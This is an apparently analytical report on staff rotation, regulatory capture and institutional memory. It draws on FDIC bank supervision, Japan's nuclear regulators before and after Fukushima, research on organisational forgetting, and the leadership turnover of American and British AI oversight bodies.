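- Case managers are themselves a safeguard against capture, because they check whether an examiner's conclusions follow from the evidence. If the chief examiner objects to a change, the dispute goes to the regional director.
- They are rarely at the bank and do not lead examinations. On average they each handle more than 26 banks, so none depends heavily on one.
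- Banks with more than $10 billion in assets already receive further review from headquarters, and state regulators share the supervision.
- The OCC and the Federal Reserve have no equivalent post, so their rules are a poor guide.
- The auditors heard the examiners' complaints but not the managers' side.
- Since chief examiners rotate, the case manager is the person who provides continuity for the FDIC, the bank and the state.

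The last reason is that rotation and memory can be jobs for different people. The examiner rotates and brings a fresh view, while the case manager stays and remembers what the bank promised four years ago. If both had to rotate, a bank could in principle have to explain its history to two newcomers.

Staggering the rotations would largely prevent that. If the chief examiner and the case manager each serve five years, and one changes halfway through the other's term, one of them will always have been with the bank for at least two and a half years. The GAO's proposal did not rule out staggering, and the OCC had promised something similar a decade earlier.

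The argument about caseloads is also weaker than it looks, because the figure of 26 banks is an average across an agency that mostly supervises small ones. A case manager for a very large bank may have far fewer. The GAO conceded that a blanket rule could be onerous, limited its recommendation to the largest and most complex banks, and removed the suggestion that case managers had to be on site. It stood by its use of interviews, explaining that it had promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation.

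The recommendation was still open in June 2026, when the GAO repeated it to the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). By then the FDIC had adopted another GAO proposal, which requires managers to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to its findings at the largest banks. This limits what any one case manager can do for a bank, so rotation would add less. Similarly, the payroll study of the revolving door found that closer monitoring reduced leniency far more than restrictions on later jobs did.

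Neither side offered data on whether banks with long-serving case managers did worse. The FDIC could find out from its records of every change a case manager makes to a bank's rating, including those the examiner accepts. If long postings make case managers more sympathetic to a bank, their changes should favour it more often the longer they stay, and less often after a new case manager takes over.

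### Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011

Frequent rotation alone does not keep regulators independent. Japan's nuclear officials changed posts every two or three years, far more often than any American bank examiner has to. Yet the inquiries that followed the Fukushima accident of March 2011 found that these officials knew too little and had given way to the companies they oversaw.

The parliamentary commission, which reported in July 2012, blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner. It described a reversal of roles in which the companies knew more than their regulators and used that advantage to delay or soften new rules. Regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the regulators did not make the company act. The government's committee of inquiry called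 for a new body with real independence and the means to recruit and keep experts.

In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, considered a rule on long blackouts. Its working group asked the electricity companies to draft the explanation of why Japan did not need one. The request shows both weaknesses, since an official with a strong technical team would have had less reason to make it, and one who wanted the rule would have known not to.

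Rotation failed to prevent this because officials rotated within a single ministry. From 2001 the regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which belonged to the economy and trade ministry and was attached to that ministry's energy agency, whose job included promoting nuclear power. An official's next post might therefore be under managers who wanted the reactors to run, and being strict could lose her the goodwill of the people who would choose that post. In the collusion model, an official's bargain ends when she changes posts, so the model does not fit a career spent within one ministry.

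*Amakudari* also tied the companies to the ministry, and staff transfers could not break those ties. In May 2011 the ministry counted 68 of its former officials who had taken posts at electricity companies over the previous fifty years.

Short postings probably made capture worse, because new regulators had to rely on the operator's explanations and were close to moving on by the time they knew enough to doubt them. This kind of capture can happen without bribes or friendships. The American rules avoid most of this problem because examiners keep their knowledge of banking when they rotate from one bank to another.

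Formal reviews did not catch the problem in advance. In 2007 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team to Japan that judged the regulator effectively independent of Japan's energy agency, though it suggested that the law could make this clearer. Reviewers who spend two weeks looking at legal powers and procedures may not see what behavior a career system rewards.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

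Japan abolished the old agency in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of parliament, and they make decisions without instructions from ministers. The authority comes under the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power.

The law also changed the rule on transfers to bar staff of the authority's secretariat, junior and senior, from moving to government bodies responsible for promoting nuclear energy. For the first five years it allowed exceptions in unavoidable cases, taking account of the official's wishes and aptitude. Japanese commentators call this the "no-return rule". Officials can still move between posts within the authority, but not to bodies where a strict regulator might have to work for people she had annoyed.

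The no-return rule should also help with expertise, though that was not its main purpose. An official who cannot go back to energy policy has more reason to make a career in safety, and the authority has more reason to train her. But ambitious young officials in the economy ministry may hesitate to take a post that bars them from returning to part of that ministry, and the authority then loses recruits who understand how energy policy is made.

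Most of the new authority's first staff, however, came from the agency it replaced, because it had to hire from the existing profession. In March 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a technical body that had supported the old regulator, and its staff roughly doubled to about 1,000. The merger brought technical specialists and administrators into the same organisation. Previously, rotating officials had made the decisions, while most of the specialists worked for a separate body that could only advise them. The authority has since also hired new graduates and experienced engineers from industry.

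In January 2016 another international team from the atomic energy agency reviewed Japan's new regulator. It praised Japan for quickly setting up an independent and open regulator and writing the lessons of Fukushima into its rules. But it advised the authority to attract competent and experienced staff and to build their skills through training, research and international cooperation. It also asked the government to change the law so that inspections could be more effective. Little more than three years after the break with the ministry, the reviewers were more worried about expertise than about independence. Parliament reformed the inspection system in 2017, and the new one took effect in 2020. The authority sent some inspectors to train with the American regulator.

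In November 2024 the authority rejected an application to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the first rejection under the rules written after the accident. During the review, the authority's staff had noticed that the operator had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents, a change that only a reviewer who knew the earlier versions was likely to spot. Regulators under the old system had never made a comparable decision, but one rejection does not prove independence, since even a captured regulator may reject a weak case.

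The no-return rule has not ended all ties between the secretariat and the economy ministry. In July 2022 the secretariat's three most senior posts all went to people who had begun their careers in the ministry. That December it emerged that secretariat staff had met the ministry's energy officials repeatedly to discuss changes to the law on how long reactors may run, before the commissioners had formally taken up the subject. The authority then agreed to publish records of such meetings. No rule about future posts could have prevented the meetings, because the secretariat officials were not going back to the ministry, but they shared a background with its staff and an interest in settling matters quietly.

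The rule also does not apply to people who come from the companies. In 2026 the authority faced criticism over staff seconded from utilities. Unlike the officials the law was written for, a secondee is expected to return to a company that may be the applicant. An engineer who resigns from a utility to join the regulator has the same knowledge of how a plant runs but no such tie. To get that knowledge without the conflict, Japan will probably have to pay enough to make resigning worthwhile, or keep secondees away from every decision that affects their company. Because the industry has only about ten reactor operators, and many of them face the same safety questions, secondees kept away from those decisions would have little useful work to do.

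## Whether records and routines can replace long-serving staff

The FDIC wanted its case managers to stay because they remember what each bank has promised. A regulator that moves such people needs another way to keep what they know. Defenders of rotation think that good files, written procedures and a proper handover can preserve most of this knowledge. Defenders of long service reply that officials seldom write down the most useful things they know. The research consists mainly of interviews and computer simulations, with a few direct measurements.

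### Where memory is kept

*Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (Pollitt, 2009) lists several places where an agency keeps its memory: what staff know, databases and paper records, the management system, and cultural norms. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) adds people and organisations outside government. Each place loses something different when an official hands over to a successor.

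| Where the memory is | What it keeps well | What a handover tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| People | Judgement, reasons, soft information about companies | Whatever the departing official did not say or teach |
| Files | Dates, data, formal decisions | The circumstances of a decision, and sometimes the location of the file |
| Procedures | Methods that worked | The reason for each step |
| Relationships | Whom to ask and whose advice to trust | The trust, which a list of contacts does not include |
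| Outside bodies | The long history of a policy | Little at the handover itself, but the newcomer depends on someone else's version |

Corbett and his co-authors argue that officials remember by telling each other stories about the past, using documents as support, and that different people hold different versions. They object to the usual picture of memory as a single store of documents, which they call "static". They support their argument with interviews with 40 people about four policies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

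In 2006 the British government announced a plan to make all new homes zero-carbon by 2016. The Zero Carbon Hub, funded jointly by government and industry, did much of the technical work. The government dropped the policy in 2015 and the Hub closed. Its managing director carried on through a new company with the same senior technical staff, and by then the people who remembered the policy best worked outside the civil service.

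The Australian state of Victoria required a smart electricity meter in every home and business, and until 2012 it left almost everything to the electricity companies. Bills rose, the meters had technical problems, and the state's auditor-general criticised the government for lack of leadership. A manager from a consumer group told Corbett and colleagues that the industry had all the expertise and that neither the government nor the regulator had any.

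The Victorian case illustrates a risk for technical regulators. An official who learns the history of a dispute from the company involved will learn the company's version of it. A former British housing minister said that lobbyists seek out each new minister immediately, and a regulator's new director can expect the same. Regulators can more safely rely on outsiders for this history when those outsiders have no stake in the decision, as with auditors, universities or retired officials.

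The idea of several living memories is a better account of how officials learn than of what a regulator owes the companies it oversees. A company licensed on certain conditions needs one authoritative text of those conditions, whatever staff say about them. The interviews also show how officials think they remember, but do not compare the quality of decisions in offices with good and bad institutional memory.

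One function of institutional memory is to entrench people who already hold power, according to Corbett and colleagues' summary of the organisational theorists Walsh and Ungson (1991). An official who alone knows why a rule exists can block any change to it, and her colleagues cannot check whether her account is right. A written record reduces this power, so an agency has reason to keep one even if its specialists never leave.

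### How agencies forget

Pollitt (2000), in *Institutional Amnesia*, described four ways a public body forgets. Staff may never record a decision, may lose the record, may be unable to retrieve it quickly, or may not think to look for it. A better archive helps with lost records and a better search tool with slow retrieval, but neither helps with decisions that were never recorded.

In the 1990s, the British telecoms regulator, OFTEL, had high staff turnover by civil service standards, did much of its business in meetings, and kept poor records of them. While it moved from paper to electronic files, apparently without a systematic plan, staff filed emails haphazardly and parts of the record disappeared. At times its consultants were the closest thing it had to an institutional memory.

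The European Commission's archives were full of evaluations of past programmes, but a senior official told Pollitt that staff had no time to read them and moved so often that some did not know they existed. Ambitious officials there moved about every three years. Pollitt relied on cases like this, and acknowledged that nobody had done the research needed to say how common the problem was.

*Why government agencies forget* (2019), a brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, describes a larger study, published as an article the same year by Alastair Stark of the University of Queensland. Stark examined what governments retained from four public inquiries, into floods in England, an earthquake in New Zealand, bushfires in Victoria and the SARS outbreak in Ontario. He drew on 100 interviews with ministers, officials and other public sector leaders, who most often blamed staff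 movement and reorganisation for the loss of institutional memory. Central agencies, which attract people on fast promotion tracks, lost institutional memory soonest. Departments with one policy area kept it a little longer, partly because interest groups kept repeating the same message.

Expert agencies had the strongest institutional memory. Their specialists stayed to develop their skills and treated preserving that memory as part of their work. This is encouraging only for technical regulators that keep their specialists. Expert agencies also tend to do narrower work than a central ministry, so they have less to remember, and the interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

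Agencies also forgot lessons for reasons other than staff movement. Some lessons got lost in complicated planning law even though officials had tried to apply them, and some forgetting was deliberate. Victoria did better by appointing an independent monitor to check whether the government was carrying out its bushfire inquiry's recommendations. ANZSOG also reports that interviewees repeatedly valued colleagues who could explain why the agency did things as it did. Stark, Gajurel and colleagues (2026), in *Memory and Institutional Amnesia in Government*, extend this work to the public services of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and likewise look for the causes in culture and relationships.

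### How far back a team can remember

Fixed-length postings limit how long a team keeps first-hand memory of its decisions. If a team has eight officials on two-year postings and one leaves every three months, four of the officials who were there for a decision will remain a year later, and none after two years.

Now suppose that the team has no posting rule and loses 25 per cent of its members a year at random. Each person has a 75 per cent chance of staying through any one year, and so a 0.75³, or 42 per cent, chance of still being there after three. The chance that she has gone is 58 per cent, and the chance that all eight have gone is 0.58⁸, or about 1 per cent. In general, if a share *q* of a team of *n* people leaves each year, the chance that no witness remains after *t* years is

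(1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*)^*n*.

A team on two-year postings also loses half its members each year, so faster turnover explains part of the difference. Four-year postings are a fairer comparison because they also replace a quarter of the team each year.

| Years since the decision | Witnesses left, two-year postings | Witnesses left, four-year postings | Average left, 25% random turnover | Chance of none left, 25% random turnover |
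|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6.0 | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3.4 | 1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 11% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 63% |

Unlike random turnover, scheduled rotation therefore sets a firm limit on how long first-hand memory lasts. Its advantage is predictability before that limit, since a manager with four-year postings knows that two witnesses will remain after three years and who they are. Under random turnover, the team will probably keep someone for much longer, but the manager cannot choose whom.

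The protection that random turnover gives depends heavily on the size of the team. A technical unit of eight people may have only one expert on each subject, and the chance that this person has left within three years of a decision is 58 per cent. With two experts, the chance that both have left is still 33 per cent. These figures assume that people leave independently of each other. The supervisors who resigned when their bank moved from Little Rock left for a shared reason, and a team can within a month lose everyone who remembers a decision if a rival hires them together or the government closes the office.

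Teams can lose institutional memory faster than published turnover rates suggest. The Institute for Government found that the British housing ministry's homelessness policy team and the Treasury's welfare team both changed almost entirely in three years. At 25 per cent annual turnover, a team of eight would have only about an 8 or 9 per cent chance of having at most one original member left after three years. For such a team to keep just one original member on average, half its members would have to leave each year. Moves within a department, which the published rates exclude, may account for much of the difference.

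Two simple changes would help a team remember further back. An agency can exempt one or two members from rotation, so that the team's memory goes back as far as their service. It can also keep a list of each post's former holders so that newcomers know whom to call, though the list is useful only if they know there is something to ask about.

### Turnover in computer simulations

The best-known argument that an organisation can benefit from losing people is a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). The simulation represents the outside world as 30 facts, each either true or false. Fifty people start with a random belief, or no belief, about each fact. The organisation has a "code" of official beliefs and procedures, which starts blank.

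In each period, people adopt the beliefs in the organisation's code with a certain probability, and the code moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does. Everyone gradually comes to agree with the code. Because nobody checks the facts directly, a false belief that everyone shares then goes uncorrected. People who learn the code slowly keep their own beliefs for longer, so more of what they know can enter the code. An organisation that trains people in its ways too quickly therefore ends up knowing less.

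Turnover is another source of disagreement. March replaced some people in each period with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than those they replaced, so the average person's knowledge fell as turnover rose. But a newcomer was occasionally right where the code was wrong. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate when people absorbed it quickly, but turnover only did harm when they absorbed it slowly, because they left before they and the organisation had learned much from each other.

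Turnover helped most when the facts changed over time. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period. A code that began entirely right and was never corrected would be right about only 75 per cent of the facts after 17 periods, and 62 per cent after 34. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then declined until it was no better than guessing. With 10 per cent of people replaced in each period, it stayed moderately accurate throughout.

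This supports some movement of staff, but much less than a two-year rotation. March's periods do not correspond to years, so only the ratios matter. In that run, a person stayed for ten periods on average, while a fact stayed true for fifty. If a period were a year, staff would stay for a decade. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to the same simulation, also found that low turnover helps.

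The gain also depends on newcomers thinking differently from the people they join. March noted that it would be much smaller if the organisation recruited people whose beliefs were already close to its code. An official who moves from one division of a ministry to another has spent years absorbing the ministry's outlook, so she brings less variety than a recruit from a university or another regulator.

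The simulation favors records in one respect, because the code survives every departure intact and everyone has access to it. In a real agency, a procedure that nobody understands may remain on paper while staff stop following it or follow it badly.

An organisation's structure affects how much knowledge it loses when staff leave. Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, simulated organisations that face a stream of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to fully understand. Staff make decisions from their own past experience, and some of them leave. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover harmed hierarchies less than teams, particularly when the task could not be split into separate parts.

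Carley located an organisation's memory in its people and in the advisory relationships between them. In a hierarchy, a manager plausibly learns over time whose advice to trust and on what, so part of the memory stays with the manager when a junior analyst leaves. If so, a regulator with fast turnover among its junior staff should take particular care to keep the people who combine their advice. Japan's pattern of short postings at every level removes that protection because the managers also move on.

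Much regulatory work is hard to split. A chemist and a statistician can review separate parts of an application for a medicine, but a reactor accident may arise from interactions between several systems, so someone has to consider them together. An agency that does such work and expects high turnover may do better with a clear chain of review than with loosely organised teams. This inference rests on Carley's simulations of organisations, which do not show how much turnover a real agency can bear.

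### Which old knowledge is worth keeping

Some of what an official knows is not worth archiving. Facts about a company, such as its largest borrowers or the name of its safety manager, go out of date quickly, while methods for testing evidence and the reasons for past decisions usually last longer. If, for example, 30 per cent of the facts in a file stopped being true each year and 3 per cent of the reasons stopped applying, about 17 per cent of the facts and 86 per cent of the reasons would still hold after five years.

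Recording the reasons for a rule also helps a successor judge when to abandon it. If the file records that a plant needs only 30 minutes of backup power because the national grid rarely fails, she can check whether the grid is still reliable. If it contains only the number, she must either keep the rule on trust or drop it without knowing what it was for.

An agency can remember too much. Pollitt pointed out that organisations that forget their past can also cling to procedures that no longer work. Stark asks in *Institutional Amnesia in Government* how much forgetting is enough, since too much remembering can discourage people from retrying something that might now succeed. A Tasmanian official similarly warned Corbett and colleagues against rejecting an idea merely because it had failed ten years earlier. It is useful to remember why an idea failed as well as the failure itself, because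 the cause may no longer exist.

Officials find the reasons for their decisions hardest to record candidly. Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government, quoted in a Civil Service World feature (Allott, 2025), says that freedom of information requests and public inquiries have made British officials nervous about their written records. Regulators have further cause for caution because a company that challenges a decision may obtain the file. The record may then give the legal grounds for a decision but omit the doubts, though the next official needs to know both.

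Bank supervision gives a rough measure of how often a regulator records reasons. In 2019 the GAO found that the FDIC did not always tell banks the cause of the problems it wanted them to fix, and the FDIC changed its guidance. In a sample of 163 later FDIC communications, 130 (80 per cent) identified a cause. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that a written instruction can get most examiners to record a reason, though some will still leave it out.

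### Handovers

Evidence on handovers is largely anecdotal. Allott describes Kathy Melling, who worked in a team of policy experts at the British health department until the government disbanded the team in 2011. A smaller team was to continue the work, but there was no formal handover. Melling had archived everything and, on her last evening, sent colleagues her personal email address. Within weeks they were writing to her for help. They had almost no knowledge of the policy, seemed to be redoing the work from scratch, and could not find her team's digital files. Melling visited them several times in her own time.

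Her files existed, so better record-keeping by her team would not have solved the problem. Her successors needed someone to tell them which files there were and where to find them. A few days of overlap might have been enough for that, but teaching them to judge the subject as she did would have taken far longer.

Overlap between outgoing and incoming staff costs proportionally more when people move often. Paying both for one month adds about 4 per cent to the cost of a two-year posting and under 2 per cent to that of a five-year one. A three-month overlap adds 12.5 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Agencies that rotate staff quickly need handovers most often, so they are the most tempted to skip them.

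Knowledge passed on only by word of mouth also shrinks at each handover. If each departing official passes on 70 per cent of what she knows about an old case, 17 per cent of the original knowledge is left after ten years of two-year postings, which involve five handovers. Five-year postings involve two handovers and leave 49 per cent. If officials passed on 90 per cent, the figures would be 59 and 81 per cent. Good handovers with short postings can therefore preserve more than poor ones with long postings. Written records avoid this loss, because the fifth successor can read the same document as the first.

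New Zealand tried to build a lasting routine when five agencies, including the police, the justice ministry and the prisons department, began to work together as a "Justice Sector" in 2008. They set up a shared secretariat, held regular meetings of their chief executives and deputies, and minuted everything. One manager told Corbett and colleagues that such processes can outlast individuals "so long as everybody doesn't change at once". Newcomers still learned a good deal by watching colleagues work. New Zealand public servants consider the arrangement one of the country's better attempts at cooperation between agencies, though they are judging the cooperation as a whole and not just its records.

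### Routines and performance

Companies provide better measurements of how well routines make up for lost staff. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* followed the stores of a large American retail chain for 48 months. Stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service on average, but turnover mattered less where managers closely followed prescribed procedures. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), based on 30 divisions of a single agency, found that performance on tasks with many set rules rose with turnover up to a point and then fell.

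Both results concern work that someone can describe in advance. They probably apply to a regulator's routine permits and fee collection, and perhaps to the standard parts of an inspection. They give little reason to expect that a checklist will help a newcomer recognise a misleading safety argument of a kind nobody has seen before.

Skills also fade in people who stay. Brachet and David studied ambulance companies and separated the experience lost when workers left from the skill lost when they went without practice. Turnover had twice the effect of fading skill, so if the two effects simply add up, fading skill accounted for about a third of the forgetting. A regulator's staff can therefore lose the ability to handle a rare event, such as a bank failure or a reactor emergency, even if nobody resigns. Written records and job security don't replace practice, so the agency would have to run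 exercises or lend its staff to places where such events occur.

### Tracking and search

A regulator can make its files more useful by tracking open problems in one place. In 2024 the GAO reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve tracked all their concerns about banks centrally, while the FDIC did so only for those serious enough to need immediate attention from the bank's board. When the auditors asked for the FDIC's other recommendations, staff had to compile them by hand from examiners' spreadsheets, and for small banks they would have had to extract them from examination documents. An FDIC analyst said the lack of central tracking made it harder to spot the same weakness at several banks. The FDIC agreed to build a central system.

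The GAO's figures also show why short postings need such a system. Of 3,793 concerns that the FDIC raised at larger banks between January 2018 and May 2023, an estimated 80 per cent closed within two years, another 14 per cent in the third year and about 2 per cent in the fourth. If examiners moved every two years, about one concern in five would still be open after everyone who was there when the agency raised it had left. Very few would be under the five-year limits that American bank regulators use, which let most examiners stay long enough to see the problems they find corrected.

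A complete record does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 and had not forgotten them, but neither agency took enforcement action that would have required the banks to fix them. A tracking system helps most when it is tied to a rule such as the one the FDIC adopted in August 2023. That rule requires examiners to consider stronger action if a bank has not corrected a problem by the next examination, and to explain in writing if they decide against it.

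Some agencies employ people to look after their records. At the British Foreign Office, research analysts provide historical background, sit in on policy meetings and keep notes of what officials say and do. Most other departments closed their historical sections in the 1990s to save money. Robin Butler, who led the civil service for much of that decade, told Allott that a historical adviser could direct officials to the person who knew about an episode. Such an adviser may be most useful for finding people who remember what happened, which becomes harder as those people leave.

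AI search is the newest possible substitute for staff memory. A system that can read every file an agency holds should help most with records that staff cannot find quickly. It could also alert officials to similar past cases when nobody thinks to look, if the agency set it up to do so. It cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down, and it may make up a plausible one instead. Haddon warned Allott that generative AI "can corrupt as well as resolve issues", but Allott's article describes no trial of it on government records.

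A convincing trial would be fairly easy to run. A regulator could ask newcomers and experienced staff what the agency had decided in a set of closed cases and why, giving half of each group an AI search tool. Some questions should have no answer in the files, to measure how often the tool invents one. If newcomers with the tool matched experienced staff on past decisions but not in assessing new evidence, the agency would know which part of its memory it could safely leave to the tool.

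## How AI oversight bodies are staffed

A new reviewer at a medicines agency can read how her predecessors handled similar drugs twenty years ago. AI oversight bodies have no such archive because the oldest date from 2023. Much of their knowledge is still unwritten and held by their first staff, so if those people leave early, their successors will have few records to learn from.

Information about who works in these bodies is incomplete. Britain's institute advertises its pay bands and EU law sets the limits on contracts in Brussels, but the American centre has disclosed very little. None of the six bodies described here appears to publish its staff's average length of service or regular counts of departures. Most of the evidence therefore concerns leaders, whose departures are reported in the news.

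### The United States

The US AI Safety Institute opened under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. In February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, she announced that she was leaving. She later joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested.

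Junior staff faced a different risk, dismissal while on probation. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, described reports of a plan to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees by targeting those still on probation, which typically lasts a year. NIST had not confirmed the plan, and the first dismissals there were far fewer than 500. If carried out in full, the plan would have removed about one in seven NIST employees and possibly most of the new institute's staff, the majority of whom had not yet finished their probation.

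The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

| Head | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | About a year, from February 2024 | Resigned soon after the change of president |
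| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | The administration removed him |
| Chris Fall | About three months, from late April 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since Fall's resignation | Still acting head on 8 November 2026 |

Burns lost the post over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, though the administration gave no detailed explanation. Someone who has worked for a company should not judge its models, but an employer normally checks for such ties before making an appointment. It can also keep a new director away from a former employer's cases, though in a centre that tests the models of a handful of companies, this would have excluded Burns from a good share of the work. Whatever the reason, a higher salary or a longer contract would not have prevented his removal after four days, because the decision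 was about who may hold the job.

A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. If so, the government chose to put a technical body under someone who would leave within months. Under the simple learning model used earlier, a person who needs a year to master a job and leaves after three months averages about 13 per cent of full competence. Fall was an experienced official and presumably did better, but he would have had little time to finish a piece of work.

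Raman had been director of NIST, an agency with thousands of employees, for only a few weeks when he also began running the centre. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) announced his appointment as its 18th director in July. When Fall left, the Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent director of the centre in the coming weeks. More than three months after Raman took over NIST, the centre still had none, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November.

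The centre's place in government has been as unsettled as its leadership. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

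President Trump has named Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, as his new AI czar, with the task of coordinating the whole field. Clayton will lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The previous AI czar, David Sacks, left in March.

If the three officials move, the government will still employ them, so it will keep what they know. But the centre will lose three of its most senior people while it has no director of its own. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Japan's old nuclear regulator is a reason to take the critics seriously. Its staff answered to a ministry that also promoted nuclear power, and the White House has likewise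 made American leadership in AI a goal. But nobody has produced an example of officials changing a finding.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If one evaluator cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, this would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The Associated Press reports that the centre has "experienced departures" but gives no number.

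It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models it tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Published reports preserve institutional memory when staff resign, because universities, companies and foreign governments keep copies. They would also help outsiders judge whether changes of leadership had harmed the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page describing a testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI, again without explanation.

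CAISSI's lack of legal powers makes turnover more disruptive. An executive order in June asked companies to submit their models 30 days before release, but submission is voluntary. A bank examiner can demand a bank's records on her first day, whereas a new head of CAISSI has to persuade companies to keep cooperating, which may be harder when the people involved have never dealt with each other.

### Britain

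Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. The institute says it employs over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Counting staff of all kinds, it grew from dozens to hundreds in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that has hired one of the institute's strategists as its chief executive. Its budget is £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. By early 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department that was then its parent.

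Rapid growth keeps average tenure short even when nobody leaves. If an organisation grows from 50 people to 200 in two years and loses no one, three-quarters of its staff will have been there for less than two years. Short average tenure at a fast-growing body is therefore not evidence that people are leaving.

The AI Security Institute pays more than ordinary civil service scales by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. The bands below come from its mid-2026 job advert, *Research Assistant*.

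| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 |

At the top level the allowance is slightly larger than the salary it supplements. The arrangement lets the institute compete for specialists without changing pay scales across the civil service, but it disadvantages people who stay, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. At level 7 the contribution comes to about £20,700, or 14 per cent of total pay, and it does not increase when someone moves up from level 6 to level 7.

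Pay has also stayed the same. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised technical jobs at levels 4 to 6 for £85,000 to £135,000, and the range was unchanged two years later. Base salaries rose by 4 per cent, but allowances fell by the same amount of money. Because prices rose, the offer became less attractive while AI companies were competing hard for the same people. The institute still kept growing, which suggests that people join for more than the salary. It also offers early access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, and freedom to publish.

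AI Safety Institute job adverts in 2024 offered contracts of 12 to 24 months, as a temporary appointment, a loan from another department or a secondment from another employer. A research assistant post in 2026 lasted six months and was meant mainly for people at the start of a research career. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also takes people on consulting contracts, according to its *Careers* page. It does not appear to publish how many of its staff are permanent, or how many 2024 recruits stayed on after their contracts ended.

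An experienced researcher on a short contract loses less time to learning the job than the learning model suggests, because she already knows part of it when she arrives. The larger loss comes when her contract ends and the oversight body loses her just as she is fully competent.

Security clearance makes short contracts more awkward. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from abroad on a two-year contract may become eligible for ordinary clearance at about the time the contract ends. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that, as a result, some experts cannot share what they know in classified settings. It also reports frustration with rigid promotion structures.

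The institute has changed its leaders often, but some of them have stayed close to it. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, became interim director general for AI in the parent department in August 2025. His new role still covered the institute, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, so his successor could ask him why he had set things up as he did. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him on an interim basis, as Transformer first reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ after less than a year.

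UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped establish the institute, then became director, and that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. Burnikell's biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he had been Head of Safety in the taskforce from which the institute grew, and had since held several leadership positions at the institute, most recently as deputy director of its research unit. UKTN, however, presented him as a recruit who had worked across government for a decade. Each of those moves would count as turnover in a record of job changes, although he worked on the same subject throughout. De Zoete and Burnikell were still running the institute on 30 November, when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

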